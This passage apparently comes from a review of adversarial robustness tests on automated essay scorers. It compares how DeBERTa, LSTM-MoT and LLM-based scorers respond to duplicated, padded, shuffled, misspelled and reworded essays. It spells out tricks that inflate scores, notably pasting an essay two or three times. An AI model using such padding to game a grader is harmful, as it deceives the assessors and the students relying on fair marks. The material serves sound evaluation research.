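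The larger drop may have occurred because the system checks for different behaviours for each skill, rather than because it detected the mismatch. A response about resolving a conflict will score low on a question about managing resources because it does not contain the behaviours listed for that skill. The same-skill version is a stricter test of relevance because the system checks for the same behaviours as before, though it may weight them differently. The score still fell by 0.73 points in that version.

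Walsh and Ivan's figures don't support their conclusion that a strong response to the wrong question is likely to get the lowest possible score. Only 13 percent of responses in the same-skill version and 35 percent in the different-skill version received the minimum, and these shares include responses that were weak to begin with. A student who has memorized one excellent answer about teamwork could score well above the average of 2.38 on other teamwork questions, because that average mixes strong and weak responses. Reporting the off-topic scores separately for each original score level would show how much a strong answer earns on the wrong question.

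## Repeating content and the effect of essay length

When adding song lyrics or facts about the Pacific to an essay changes its score, the cause could be the new subject, the new style or the extra words. Repeating a sentence from the essay helps separate these causes, because it stays on topic and keeps the student's vocabulary but adds no ideas. If the score rises, the scorer has very probably rewarded length, or something that grows with length, such as the number of relevant words. Repetition is also an easy trick for a student, and repeated paragraphs caused e-rater's largest errors in the 2001 study.

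### Repeated sentences and fixed length

In their repetition test, Kabra and colleagues divide an essay into three equal parts, pick random sentences from each part and add them back as a block. One altered answer, about plans to dock airships at the Empire State Building, repeats that a law stopped airships from flying too low over the city. LSTM-MoT gave the answer 4 out of 4 before and after the change.

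The test does not fully isolate the effect of length. A block of sentences from three different parts of an essay is also incoherent, so a scorer that responds to the order of ideas might lower the score for that reason. The expected drop is also small, since readers in the survey took off less for repetition than for any of the other seven alterations.

To separate the effect of length from that of the added text, the team ran its addition tests in two versions, one that let the essay grow and one that kept it at its original length. When the essay could grow, the share of scores that rose was 12 percentage points higher for insertions at the start and 7 points higher for insertions at the end, but no different for insertions in the middle. The average size of the rises and falls was similar in both versions, so the extra words made undeserved rises more common but not larger.

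Kabra and colleagues conclude that scores depend on length when text is inserted at the start or end of an essay. But their comparison covers all kinds of added text, not only repetition, and it changes more than length. Keeping an essay at its original length means removing some of the student's own sentences to fit the new ones, which could also make score increases less common. Neither explanation fits the result for insertions in the middle, where a program that counted words would have responded to the extra words just as much.

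### Doubling and tripling whole essays

Ravindran and Choi made a simpler alteration by adding one or two complete copies of each essay to its end, then scored the result with their DeBERTa model. The original text stays intact, and repetition is the only new flaw.

Doubling essays by repeating their content raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on the scale from 1 to 6, and tripling them raised scores by 1.28. After rounding to whole points, most of the doubled essays gained at least one point, but only about 10 percent gained two. About half of the tripled essays gained one point, and 40 percent gained two. Very few essays lost points, so a student would have risked almost nothing by trying this. The scorer's error is larger than the rise in score because a reader would mark a duplicated essay down.

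The gains depended on the score human raters gave the original essay. The last column shows the difference between the doubled and tripled versions.

| Human score | Doubled | Tripled | Effect of the third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 | +1.12 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.91 | +1.42 | +0.51 |
| 3 | +0.99 | +1.49 | +0.50 |
| 4 | +1.04 | +1.33 | +0.29 |
| 5 | +0.78 | +0.71 | −0.07 |
| 6 | +0.27 | +0.01 | −0.26 |
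| All essays | +0.93 | +1.28 | +0.35 |

The paper's text gives a gain of 1.42 for tripled essays with a human score of 3, but in its table that figure is for essays with a score of 2, and the gain at 3 is 1.49. The text also places the largest gains at scores 3 and 4. This is true of doubling, but tripling helped essays at 2 and 3 the most. Both doubling and tripling work best on weak and middling essays, where an extra point could turn a fail into a pass.

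The ceiling effect explains why essays at level 6 gained little from doubling, but not why the third copy lowered their scores, since a ceiling alone would leave tripled essays scoring about as high as doubled ones. The scores may have dropped because the best essays tend to be long, so three copies make a text far longer than any in the training data, and the model's output for such a text is hard to predict. The score changes at this level had a standard deviation of 0.6 points around an average of almost zero, so the scores of some tripled essays must have dropped substantially.

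A scorer can also pass a duplication test simply because it never processes the second copy. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many accept only a limited number. If an essay already fills the limit, adding a copy cannot change the score. The longest essay in PERSUADE 2.0 has 1,902 tokens, or 5,706 when tripled. Ravindran and Choi give DeBERTa's limit as 24,528 tokens. Their formula yields 12,276, but either limit is large enough for all three copies.

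### A scorer that marked duplicates down

When Walsh and Ivan repeated the doubling test on Acuity Insights' LLM-based system, duplication instead lowered the average score slightly (d = −0.24). They suggest that the second copy made the responses less clear, and that LLM-based scoring could overcome the older systems' dependence on length.

A duplicated response shows exactly the same behaviours as the original, so its score should have stayed the same instead of dropping slightly. A small drop does less harm than a rise, because no student can gain from it, but it suggests that something other than the listed behaviours affects the score. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because restating the scenario also made responses much longer and hardly changed their scores.

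The two experiments also differ in much more than the model.

| | Ravindran and Choi | Walsh and Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Argumentative essays from grades 6 to 12 | Short responses, 54 words on average |
| What the test measures | Quality of writing | Personal and professional skills |
| Scorer | One network turns the whole text into a score | An LLM looks for behaviours and a regression weights them |
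| Sample | 10,356 essays | 545 responses, spread across the score scale |
| Shift after doubling, as % of score range | +19% | −7% |

Each of the first three differences could explain the contrast. The short responses average fewer than three sentences, so the second copy starts almost at once and is easy to notice. In an essay of several hundred words, the second copy may look more like further paragraphs of argument. Length is probably also a weaker sign of quality on a test of personal skills, because a student can suggest a sensible compromise in one sentence, while an argument needs room for reasons and examples. If so, length was less closely related to the human ratings that Acuity Insights used to build its system, which would make the system less likely to reward long responses.

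The design of the scorer may matter most. The regression works from the LLM's judgments about behaviours, so a second copy of the text can raise the score only if it changes those judgments. If a response suggests a compromise, the LLM should find that behaviour whether the suggestion appears once or twice. DeBERTa predicts the score directly from the text, so it can use any property of the text that helped it predict human scores in training.

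The contrast therefore doesn't show that LLMs in general resist repetition. It is also unclear whether DeBERTa counts as an LLM, since Ravindran and Choi call it one while Walsh and Ivan put it among the systems that are not LLM-based. A fairer comparison would score the same essays, in original and doubled form, with DeBERTa, with an LLM that gives an overall score directly, and with the same LLM supplying features to a regression. If only the third scorer resisted duplication, the resistance would be due to the features and the regression, not the LLM. Walsh and Ivan acknowledge that they studied one system and one test, and they recommend testing systems that use LLMs in other ways.

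### How length becomes a proxy during training

DeBERTa learned to use length because length helps predict the human scores of ordinary essays, although nobody gave it a word count or told it to reward long essays. The training set contains no duplicated essays with low scores, so the model never has to learn to score a 300-word text copied twice below 600 words of argument.

*Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) describes another large set of argumentative essays, scored from 1 to 6. Higher-scoring essays are generally much longer, but lengths overlap considerably between score levels. A scorer trained on such essays must learn more than length to score the long, weak ones correctly, though these still differ from a decent essay pasted in twice.

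Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, tested how much a neural network gains when its design lets length through. They started from LSTM-MoT's method of averaging the network's states. If hₜ is the state after word t and L is the number of words, the essay's representation is

v = (1 / L) × Σ hₜ

In their modified version, they divided by the average length of all essays on the same question, L̄, instead of by the essay's own length:

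v = (1 / L̄) × Σ hₜ

This seemingly minor change matters a lot for repetition. In the first version, doubling an essay doubles the word count and roughly doubles the sum, so the average should hardly change. It may change a little because the network's states in the second copy still carry some information from the first. In the second version, the divisor stays the same, so the representation becomes roughly twice as large. The network can then use size as a sign of length, which puts short essays at a disadvantage from the start.

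On ASAP, where length and human scores have an average correlation of 0.70, the modification raised QWK from 0.736 to 0.766. This let a very simple network match SkipFlow, which had reached 0.764 with a special component for coherence. Jeon and Strube also tested the modification on a set of TOEFL essays, where the correlation is only 0.59. It did not improve accuracy, which was 64.2 percent before and 64.0 percent after. They conclude that neural scorers may succeed on ASAP partly because length and scores are so strongly linked there.

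The breakdown by question weakens this argument. QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706 on question 8, which accounts for about 70 percent of the total gain. The average gain on the other seven questions was only about 0.01. Yet question 8 is the one on which Jeon and Strube report a relatively low correlation between length and scores, so their explanation gives the least reason to expect a large gain there.

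Jeon and Strube also made the same modification to a scorer built on XLNet, a transformer that can process texts of any length. QWK on ASAP barely changed, from 0.766 to 0.767. They take this as support for the view that such models learn properties of language from the text. But the modification may have added no new information because the model had already picked up length from the text, which the duplication results for DeBERTa show a transformer can do.

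As a remedy, Jeon and Strube added a feature that compares the mix of words in an essay with the mix in low-, middle- and high-scoring essays. It raised QWK on ASAP to 0.772 for the simple network and 0.786 for XLNet, and it also improved accuracy on TOEFL. Doubling an essay leaves the proportions of its words unchanged, so this feature on its own would give no credit for a second copy. But the scorer kept its other part, which is sensitive to length, and Jeon and Strube tested only unaltered essays. Their results show better agreement with raters, but a duplication test would still be needed to show better resistance to padding.

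### How far DeBERTa is from a word counter

A rough calculation shows what a scorer would do with an essay of average length if it used only the word count. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, report a correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores in ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of nearly 25,000 essays with scores from 1 to 6. The essays have an average of 363 words, with a standard deviation of 148.5, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.01. The best straight-line prediction from length therefore has a slope of

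0.71 × 1.01 / 148.5 = 0.0048 points per word

A scorer that only counted words would add about 1.75 points when a 363-word essay was doubled. DeBERTa added 0.93 on average, a little over half as much, although on a different collection of essays. It clearly responds to more than length, as its reaction to scrambled words also suggests, but the rise is still a serious fault because the score should fall in this test.

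Some of the model's dependence on length may come from the human raters whose scores it learned to predict. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* analyses scores from highly trained raters and finds that length affects them even after accounting for language proficiency. Researchers disagree about whether this effect is a bias or a legitimate part of judging writing. Testing with duplicated text avoids the dispute because the second copy adds length but no new reasons or examples.

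### Length in LLMs that score essays directly

An LLM that scores essays from written instructions has not been trained on scored essays for the task, so it has had less opportunity to learn that raters prefer long ones. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, tested four small LLMs on 1,199 ASAP essays. They asked each model for one overall score and, separately, for scores on criteria such as organization, which they combined in two ways. This made twelve combinations of model and method.

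In eleven of the twelve cases, the models became harsher relative to human raters as essays got longer. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave overall scores that were too high by 22 percent of the score range for the shortest quarter of the essays and too low by 7 percent for the longest quarter. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models would give the largest penalties to the students who write the most.

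That warning doesn't necessarily mean that the models penalize length. Human scores rise with length in ASAP, so a program that gave every essay the same middle score would also score short essays too high and long ones too low. The small models were not far from such a program when they gave overall scores, with an average QWK between 0.06 and 0.23. For two of the models, the pattern nearly disappeared when they scored separate criteria and the team rescaled the results. This also improved their agreement with the raters compared with overall scoring.

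The same experiment included a program that scored essays by word count alone. Its average QWK was 0.523, well below the 0.769 between two human raters but above the 0.388 of the best LLM in the study.

The largest of these models has only 3 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Kucia and colleagues tested larger models. They compared how strongly essay length correlated with human scores and with the scores of their best model, Llama-3.1-70B, in three collections.

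| Collection | Writers | Human scores and length | Llama scores and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | US students in grades 6 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Learners of English | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Learners of English | 0.18 | 0.33 |

They interpret the lower correlation between Llama's scores and essay length on ASAP 2.0 (0.47, compared with 0.71 for human scores) as a sign that the model follows the scoring guide more strictly and avoids the human tendency to confuse length with quality. Imperfect agreement between the model and the raters could explain it just as well. If length were related to the model's scores only through qualities that the raters also reward, the model's correlation with length would be about 0.71 multiplied by the correlation between model and human scores. Using the QWK between model and human scores, about 0.6, as a rough substitute for that correlation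 gives 0.43, close to the actual 0.47.

On ELLIPSE, by the same reasoning, the model gave credit for length, or for something that accompanies length, where the raters did not. Even perfect agreement with the raters would produce a correlation of only 0.18, and the model's was 0.33. Five of the six ELLIPSE criteria concern language, such as grammar and vocabulary. The model may have been rewarding well-developed ideas rather than length itself, although scores on those five criteria should not depend on ideas. Results from one collection of essays may also not carry over to another. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement of GPT and Llama models with human graders was fairly weak and varied with the characteristics of the essays.

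The evidence is clearer in a related task, the reviewing of research papers, where the *MMReview* (2025) tests found that LLMs tended to give longer manuscripts higher scores in a way that did not match human reviewers' judgments. Longer papers may also contain more experiments or a fuller analysis, however, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of these from that of padding. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Kucia and colleagues lengthened essays to test whether padding alone would raise the score, and Nguyen and colleagues list deliberate changes in length among the things they did not test.

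## Deleting, reordering and rewording the student's own text

Deleting, reordering or rewording a student's sentences damages the essay, whereas adding or repeating text leaves those sentences intact. These tests show whether the score falls when an argument loses its conclusion, order or grammar.

### Deleting the opening, the ending or random sentences

Kabra and colleagues deleted sentences from the beginning, the end or random positions in an essay, and each deletion should harm the essay differently. The opening usually states the main point, so without it the reader has to guess what the later paragraphs are for. Deleting the ending removes the sentences that draw the argument together. Deleting random sentences breaks the links between ideas, for example when "this policy" remains but the sentence that introduced the policy is gone.

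In one example, an essay about removing offensive books from libraries lost its opening sentences. LSTM-MoT and the memory network then lowered its score by one point, SkipFlow and the BERT-based scorer raised it by one, and EASE left it unchanged.

Deletions also affected the scorers differently across the whole set of essays. LSTM-MoT raised only 8.5 percent of the scores after a deletion, and its average fall was 26.4 percent of the score range. The BERT-based scorer followed a similar pattern with larger changes, while EASE and SkipFlow changed their scores least. The memory network raised 54 percent of the scores by an average of 30 percent of the range and lowered the rest by 22 percent, so deletions raised its average score by about 6 percent of the range.

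Three of the five scorers raised the scores of more than half of the essays when the ending was deleted. Kabra and colleagues do not name the three in their discussion, but LSTM-MoT cannot be one of them. It raised an average of 8.5 percent of the scores across the three deletion tests, so it raised at most 25.5 percent in any one test. The BERT-based scorer behaved similarly, so the three are most likely EASE, SkipFlow and the memory network.

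The team infers that scorers are poor at checking for a proper conclusion, but the software removes the last sentences whether or not they conclude anything. The survey of 200 people did not cover this test, so there is no human estimate of how many essays needed their endings. Still, it is hard to believe that removing the endings improved more than half of the essays.

### Separating lost content from lost length

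A lower score after a deletion does not prove that the scorer responds to content, because a program that only counts words would lower the score too. In the ASAP 2.0 essays, each extra word is associated with about 0.0048 more points on a scale from 1 to 6. At that rate, deleting a quarter of an average 363-word essay would lower a word counter's score by about 0.44 points, or 9 percent of the score range. If a real scorer's scores fall by about that much, the deletion test does not show whether it responds to content or to length.

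A tester can separate the two by replacing the deleted text with neutral text of equal length. In the invented paragraph about opening a school library on Saturdays, the third sentence gives the only evidence that students would come: "Last winter the library opened for two Saturdays before exams, and every seat was taken." It has 15 words, and so does this replacement:

> Opening the library on Saturdays is an idea that people at our school could consider.

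The new sentence is relevant and grammatical, but it tells the reader nothing new. The tester then scores three versions of the paragraph. These are invented results for two scorers:

| Version | Words | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Evidence deleted | 45 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Evidence replaced with neutral sentence | 60 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

In an ordinary deletion test, the scorers look identical because both take off half a point. The third version shows the difference:

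total shift = (replaced − original) + (deleted − replaced)

The first bracket measures the effect of losing content at constant length, and the second measures the effect of losing length. For scorer A, lost content accounts for −0.1 of the −0.5 shift and lost length for −0.4. For scorer B, the whole shift comes from lost content.

The method depends on the replacement being neutral. A scorer might raise the score because the sentence above repeats "library" and "Saturdays", or lower it because the sentence is padding. The tester can check this by adding the same sentence to the intact paragraph and seeing whether the score changes. Using several replacements also reduces the risk that one odd sentence determines the result.

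Kabra and colleagues' fixed-length additions can't substitute for this test because they replace some of the student's text with lyrics or facts about other subjects, which removes content and damages relevance at the same time. Huang and colleagues' procedure comes closer because their LLM had to keep each response within 10 percent of its original length. Responses to the longest task in their study average about 214 words, so their length could change by about 21 words, far less than in a 25 percent deletion. An LLM with similar instructions could replace an essay's evidence with vague statements, and human raters could check that nothing else had changed.

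### Shuffling sentences

Reordering avoids the problem of length because every word stays in the essay. In Kabra and colleagues' example, a student explains how the setting affected a cyclist. The student first says that it affected him a lot, then cites the heat and then the hills. The shuffled version begins "Another reason is because the road turned into hills", so the reader doesn't yet know what the reason is for. The memory network gave both versions 3 out of 3.

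The team reports combined results for its three tests that modify an essay by shuffling sentences, inserting grammatical errors or replacing words with synonyms. EASE, SkipFlow and the memory network raised more than half of the scores. This result is especially poor for SkipFlow, whose designers intended it to capture coherence. LSTM-MoT lowered 89 percent of the scores, by an average of 23 percent of the score range.

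An earlier experiment with LSTM-MoT gave a very different result. In *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018) took 2,081 high-scoring ASAP essays and made ten copies of each with the sentences in random order. Their version of LSTM-MoT scored the original higher than its shuffled copy only 43 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance.

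The result is plausible because LSTM-MoT scores the average of its states, and each state depends largely on the words just before it. Shuffling whole sentences keeps most of those words together, so the average should change little and the score could rise or fall slightly.

Kabra and colleagues' figure is hard to reconcile with this. Assuming equal numbers of essays in each test, LSTM-MoT must have lowered at least 67 percent of the scores in the shuffling test to reach 89 percent overall, even if it lowered every score in the grammar and synonym tests. The choice of essays does not explain the gap, because Farag and colleagues used only high-scoring essays, which have more room to fall and so should have produced more drops.

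The same study shows that the shuffled essays contain plenty of evidence that their sentences are out of order. Farag and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate whether each group of three neighbouring sentences is in its original order, and they averaged these estimates to get the essay's coherence score. The original essay scored higher than its own shuffled copy about 95 percent of the time.

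The coherence network did less well in a stricter comparison, between each original and all the shuffled essays on the same question, where it scored the original higher only 69 percent of the time. This comparison is closer to real scoring, where the program has only one version of each essay. When Farag and colleagues joined the coherence network to LSTM-MoT and trained both together, the combined scorer ranked the original higher about 77 percent of the time in both comparisons. Its QWK on ordinary essays was 0.724, against 0.739 for LSTM-MoT alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

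Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), who developed the BERT-based scorer, instead used QWK to measure the effect of shuffling. In *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, they made a shuffled copy of every ASAP essay and treated zero as its correct score. They describe these copies as having permuted paragraphs, but in the experiment they permuted sentences.

They compared their full scorer with two simpler versions of it, one a neural network and the other a program with hand-built features.

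| Version | QWK on ordinary essays | QWK with shuffled copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 0.730 | 0.119 |
| Hand-built features only | 0.718 | 0.128 |
| Full scorer with coherence score | 0.773 | 0.651 |

The version with hand-built features was almost certain to fail. Its features include word count, average sentence length and vocabulary size, and shuffling sentences changes none of these. It must therefore have given each shuffled essay nearly the same score as the original. The full scorer did much better because its designers added a coherence score to guard against such essays.

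But the very low QWK values exaggerate the problem because they measure agreement with a score of zero, which is too harsh for a shuffled essay. Readers in the survey took about a quarter off the score of such an essay. A scorer that did the same would also have had a low QWK, even though its scores would have been reasonable.

### Scrambled words and moved paragraphs

When Ravindran and Choi scrambled all the words of an essay, their DeBERTa scorer lowered the score by an average of 2.10 points. The scrambled text had the same length and vocabulary as the original, so neither length nor vocabulary can be enough for a high score.

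The best and worst essays are five points apart on the human scale. Scrambling reduced the gap by 3.9 points because the best essays lost far more. DeBERTa therefore needs readable sentences to tell most good essays from bad ones. This also refines the result for duplicated essays, since the scorer seems to reward length only when the words form normal sentences.

When Ravindran and Choi scrambled larger blocks of text, scores fell by only 0.06 points. They suggest that the scorer may be largely insensitive to the order of ideas. They also note that their software moved spans of text separated by line breaks rather than individual sentences. Students usually start a new line for a new paragraph, so the test mostly moved whole paragraphs. It left essays without line breaks unchanged.

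Moving paragraphs does less damage than shuffling sentences. An essay of 20 sentences in five equal paragraphs has 19 pairs of consecutive sentences, 15 of them within a paragraph. Moving whole paragraphs keeps all 15 intact. Shuffling the sentences individually keeps only about one of the 19 on average, because each pair has a 1 in 20 chance of staying together in the same order. Some paragraphs can also change places without harm, for example if each gives a separate reason for the same claim.

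A later experiment suggests that true sentence shuffling would barely have changed DeBERTa's scores either. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, altered essays from two collections by learners of English, TOEFL11 and ELLIPSE, and scored them on a scale from 1 to 5. Shuffling all the sentences in an essay lowered the scores from their DeBERTa model by 0.06 points on TOEFL11 and 0.07 on ELLIPSE. They trained their model separately from Ravindran and Choi's and on different essays, but the result is almost identical.

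When Wang and colleagues swapped the positions of 30 percent of the words in half of the sentences, DeBERTa's scores for the TOEFL essays fell by 1.24 points, about 20 times as much as when they shuffled the sentences. Together, the two studies indicate that DeBERTa scorers respond to the order of words within sentences but hardly at all to the order of the sentences.

Generative LLMs responded more to sentence order. Given instructions but no scored examples, GPT-3.5 scored the shuffled TOEFL essays 0.42 points lower, GPT-4 0.29 lower and Llama-3-70B 0.19 lower. These models agreed less with human raters on unaltered essays than DeBERTa did, with a QWK between 0.38 and 0.41 compared with DeBERTa's 0.74.

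The LLMs' sensitivity is modest, however. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write feedback on original and altered essays, then asked three trained annotators to identify the alteration from the feedback alone. The annotators succeeded for 80 percent of the 25 pairs with swapped words, but only 20 percent (5 pairs) of the 25 with sentences shuffled across the whole text. One likely reason is that GPT-4 had already criticized the organization of many of the originals, so the two pieces of feedback looked similar.

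### Grammatical errors

Kabra and colleagues' grammar test adds errors in steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Anita is going to the park for a walk. |
| Wrong articles | Anita is going to an park for the walk. |
| Wrong verb form | Anita go to an park for the walk. |
| Informal spelling | anita go 2 an park 4 the walk |

In a separate alteration, the software changes the order of the sentence parts, as in "Anita to the park is going for a walk."

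Most of the scorers did better on the grammatical error test than on the shuffling or synonym tests. Only 36 percent of scores rose overall, but EASE raised 83 percent. If the 36 percent is an average over the five scorers, the other four raised an average of about 24 percent. Kabra and colleagues conclude that EASE has trouble recognizing grammatical errors. That would explain unchanged scores, but not why errors would raise a score.

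EASE's figure looks less like a reaction to grammar next to its other results. It also raised about 80 percent of the scores when the team added text. LSTM-MoT was just as consistent in the opposite direction:

| Alteration | Scores that rose | Average rise | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added | 8.6% | 6.1% | 27% |
| Text deleted | 8.5% | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| Order, grammar or words modified | 11% | 6% | 23% |

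These alterations damage an essay in very different ways, and some leave every idea in place, so it is odd that they lower the score by about the same amount. Kabra and colleagues call LSTM-MoT the best of the five scorers, but an oversensitive program that took a quarter of the score range off any altered essay would produce the same table without being good at judging essays.

A fault in the procedure could also produce such uniform results. If the software changed the formatting of every essay it altered, the new formatting might have changed the scores, rather than the intended damage. A tester could rule this out by passing unaltered essays through the same software and checking that their scores stay the same. Kabra and colleagues report no such check, which makes the conflict with Farag and colleagues' result for LSTM-MoT harder to resolve.

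The steps of the grammar test also mix grammatical errors with informal language, and scorers may treat these very differently. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested them separately, with two LLMs that graded essays on a ten-point scale. A LLaMA model took off 0.60 points for grammatical errors and 1.90 for informal language, and a Qwen model took off 0.30 and 1.20. An LLM that lowered the score of "anita go 2 an park 4 the walk" might be responding mainly to the "2" and the "4".

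The number of errors also matters when comparing the effects of different error types. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, subject-verb agreement errors lowered DeBERTa's scores on the TOEFL essays by 0.35 points and spelling errors lowered them by 0.92. But the software put agreement errors in half of the sentences, whereas it misspelled 30 percent of the words in half of the sentences. An essay of 20 sentences and 350 words would then have about 10 agreement errors, if each affected sentence gets one, and about 52 misspellings. On those counts, each agreement error would lower the score by 0.035 points and each misspelling by only 0.018.

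A tester who adds spelling errors to short answers should not assume that the scorer treats them separately from grammar errors. Huang and colleagues found internal directions for grammar and spelling in language models, but the two were statistically indistinguishable in short answers of about 47 words.

### Synonyms that fit and synonyms that don't

For their vocabulary test, Kabra and colleagues replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, but left common words such as "the" alone. In one essay arguing that computers are good for society, the student wrote that a computer "makes life easier" and asked how people would keep in touch "if we didn't have computers". In the altered version, computers make existence easier, and the question begins "If we didn't have server". LSTM-MoT gave the original a 9 and the altered version a 10, on a scale from 2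 to 12.

Other replacements in the same essay, such as "numerous reasons" for "many reasons", do no harm.

The purpose of the test changes when each synonym is chosen to suit its sentence. Tashu and Horváth (2022), in *Synonym-Based Essay Generation and Augmentation for Robust Automatic Essay Scoring*, selected the most important words in an essay and used BERT to replace them with similar ones. They consider this a small change that should not affect the score much, so they count a large shift as a failure. Kabra and colleagues expect the opposite, and both can be right, because WordNet offers synonyms without regard to the sentence, while BERT proposes words that suit the context.

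A replacement word can fit the context and still change the meaning. "He was a sad man" reads as naturally as "He was a happy man", but swapping one adjective for the other could reverse a student's point. A tester therefore has to check separately that the new word fits and that it preserves the meaning.

Rewriting a whole answer may harm a scorer's performance less than replacing single words. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, paraphrasing students' short answers had a negligible or slightly positive effect on the LLM grader's performance, whereas synonym replacement did the most harm. A paraphrase can change more words than synonym replacement does, but it changes them together, so the new sentence can still make sense. This suggests that the LLM was reacting to damaged meaning rather than to unfamiliar wording.

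### Spelling when spelling does not count

The scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested assesses skills such as teamwork, so misspellings should not affect its scores. The second column below shows the share of five-letter words that would contain no random errors, which is (1 − p)⁵ for an error rate of p per character.

| Error rate per character | Five-letter words left intact | Average score | Cohen's d |
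|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.11 | – |
| 10% | 59% | 3.21 | +0.09 |
| 20% | 33% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 17% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 12% | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 8% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

At an error rate of 30 percent, five out of six five-letter words contain at least one error, but the average score is only 0.13 points lower. In Walsh and Ivan's example sentence for this level, "spelling errors" becomes "speloiVg errgprs". A person can just about read the sentence, and the LLM in their system evidently could too. Between 35 and 40 percent, as the text becomes unreadable, the average score drops by more than half a point.

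The flat part of the curve is appropriate for this test, but it would be a serious fault in a writing test that counts spelling, such as the one in Texas. An essay with errors in most of its words should not get almost the same score on that kind of test.

LLMs do penalize spelling errors when the task calls for it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 took 0.80 points off TOEFL essays in which about 15 percent of the words were misspelled. In Walsh and Ivan's responses, an error rate of 5 percent put an error in about 23 percent of the five-letter words, but the average score fell by only 0.05 points. Both scales run from 1 to 5. The models and texts differ, but the most likely explanation for the contrast is that Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score the quality of writing, while Walsh and Ivan asked their LLM only about relevant behaviours.

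*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* reports a similar contrast within one model. The grammatical errors that lowered the scores LLaMA gave essays by 0.60 points did not lower the scores it gave answers to maths problems. The same model can thus penalise errors in one subject and ignore them in another, although this may not match what a particular test requires.

### Simpler and more sophisticated versions

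For the responses that an LLM rewrote at different reading levels, Walsh and Ivan measured the level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula's score rises only when sentences or words get longer. It is a rough measure of sophistication because it doesn't reflect whether the words are well chosen or the sentences make sense.

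In one example, a student suggests that the two group leaders "could have combined structure with input by first outlining a rough timeline". In the simpler version, they "could make a plan and ask the group to help". The grade level fell from 11.7 to 2.5, but both versions scored 4.6 out of 5.

Over all 545 responses, the average score rose slightly with the reading level:

| Average grade level | Average words | Average score |
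|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 |
| 10.5 (original) | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 |

Walsh and Ivan conclude that sentence structure and vocabulary hardly affect the system's scoring, because versions up to about six grade levels apart received similar scores. However, the average score rose by 0.33 points from the simplest version to the most complex, slightly more than the 0.29-point drop from duplicating a response. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because the simplest versions were also 22 percent shorter than the originals and the LLM may have dropped details along with the difficult words. Rewriting the responses at a fixed length and having people check that each suggestion is still there would show how much of the effect is due to style.

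Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 correct the errors in each essay and then rewrite the corrected version with richer or plainer vocabulary and sentence structure. Writing quality counted toward the score in their experiment, and the richer versions usually scored higher. On the TOEFL essays, the richer versions gained 0.33 points when DeBERTa scored them, 0.66 with GPT-4 and 1.19 with Llama-3-70B. On ELLIPSE, the gain with Llama was 1.63 points, about 40 percent of the score range.

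A gain that large is doubtful, judging by the rewrites. One student wrote about wanting to open a shop for shoes and clothes. In the richer version, the student hopes to "inaugurate my own boutique" and sell "premium-branded footwear" in "this emporium". The words are rarer and the sentences longer, in line with the scoring guides for language tests, but many teachers would find the style pompous. Wang and colleagues checked the rewrites with measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and similarity to the original, none of which shows whether a human rater would have scored the essay a point and a half higher.

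## What the shifts show about what scorers track

A shift in one test usually has several possible explanations. DeBERTa's higher scores for duplicated essays could mean that its scores depend only on word count, or on word count and something else. Running several tests on the same scorer narrows the possibilities, because each explanation predicts a different set of shifts.

### Comparing the explanations

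The table below gives the predictions for four simple scorers. Vocabulary means which words an essay contains, regardless of their order. Local fluency means that neighbouring words form normal phrases and sentences. The last row gives the mean shifts Ravindran and Choi measured for DeBERTa on the 1-to-6 scale.

| What the scorer tracks | Essay duplicated | Words scrambled | Sentences reordered | Ten high-scoring words added |
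|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | Large rise | No change | No change | Tiny rise |
| Vocabulary only | No change | No change | No change | Rise |
| Local fluency plus length | Rise | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Overall quality | Fall | Large fall | Fall | Small fall |
| DeBERTa's actual shifts | +0.93 | −2.10 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

Scores rose after duplication and fell after scrambling, and only a scorer that tracks fluency plus length fits both results. Tracking length alone would explain the rise, but the fall rules out both length alone and vocabulary alone, since scrambling changes neither. A scorer that tracked overall quality would lower the score after scrambling but would not raise it after duplication.

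The other two tests add less evidence. Reordering barely changed the score, which is evidence against the scorer tracking overall quality, but the software mostly moved whole paragraphs, which may do little harm to an essay. The added words lowered the score slightly, although they should have raised it if DeBERTa tracked vocabulary alone.

This is an inference from one model, trained on one collection of essays. Ravindran and Choi call the use of a single kind of model a major limitation of their study. The table also lists only four candidates. A scorer that also judged the argument could produce much the same shifts if its credit for length outweighed the harm from repetition.

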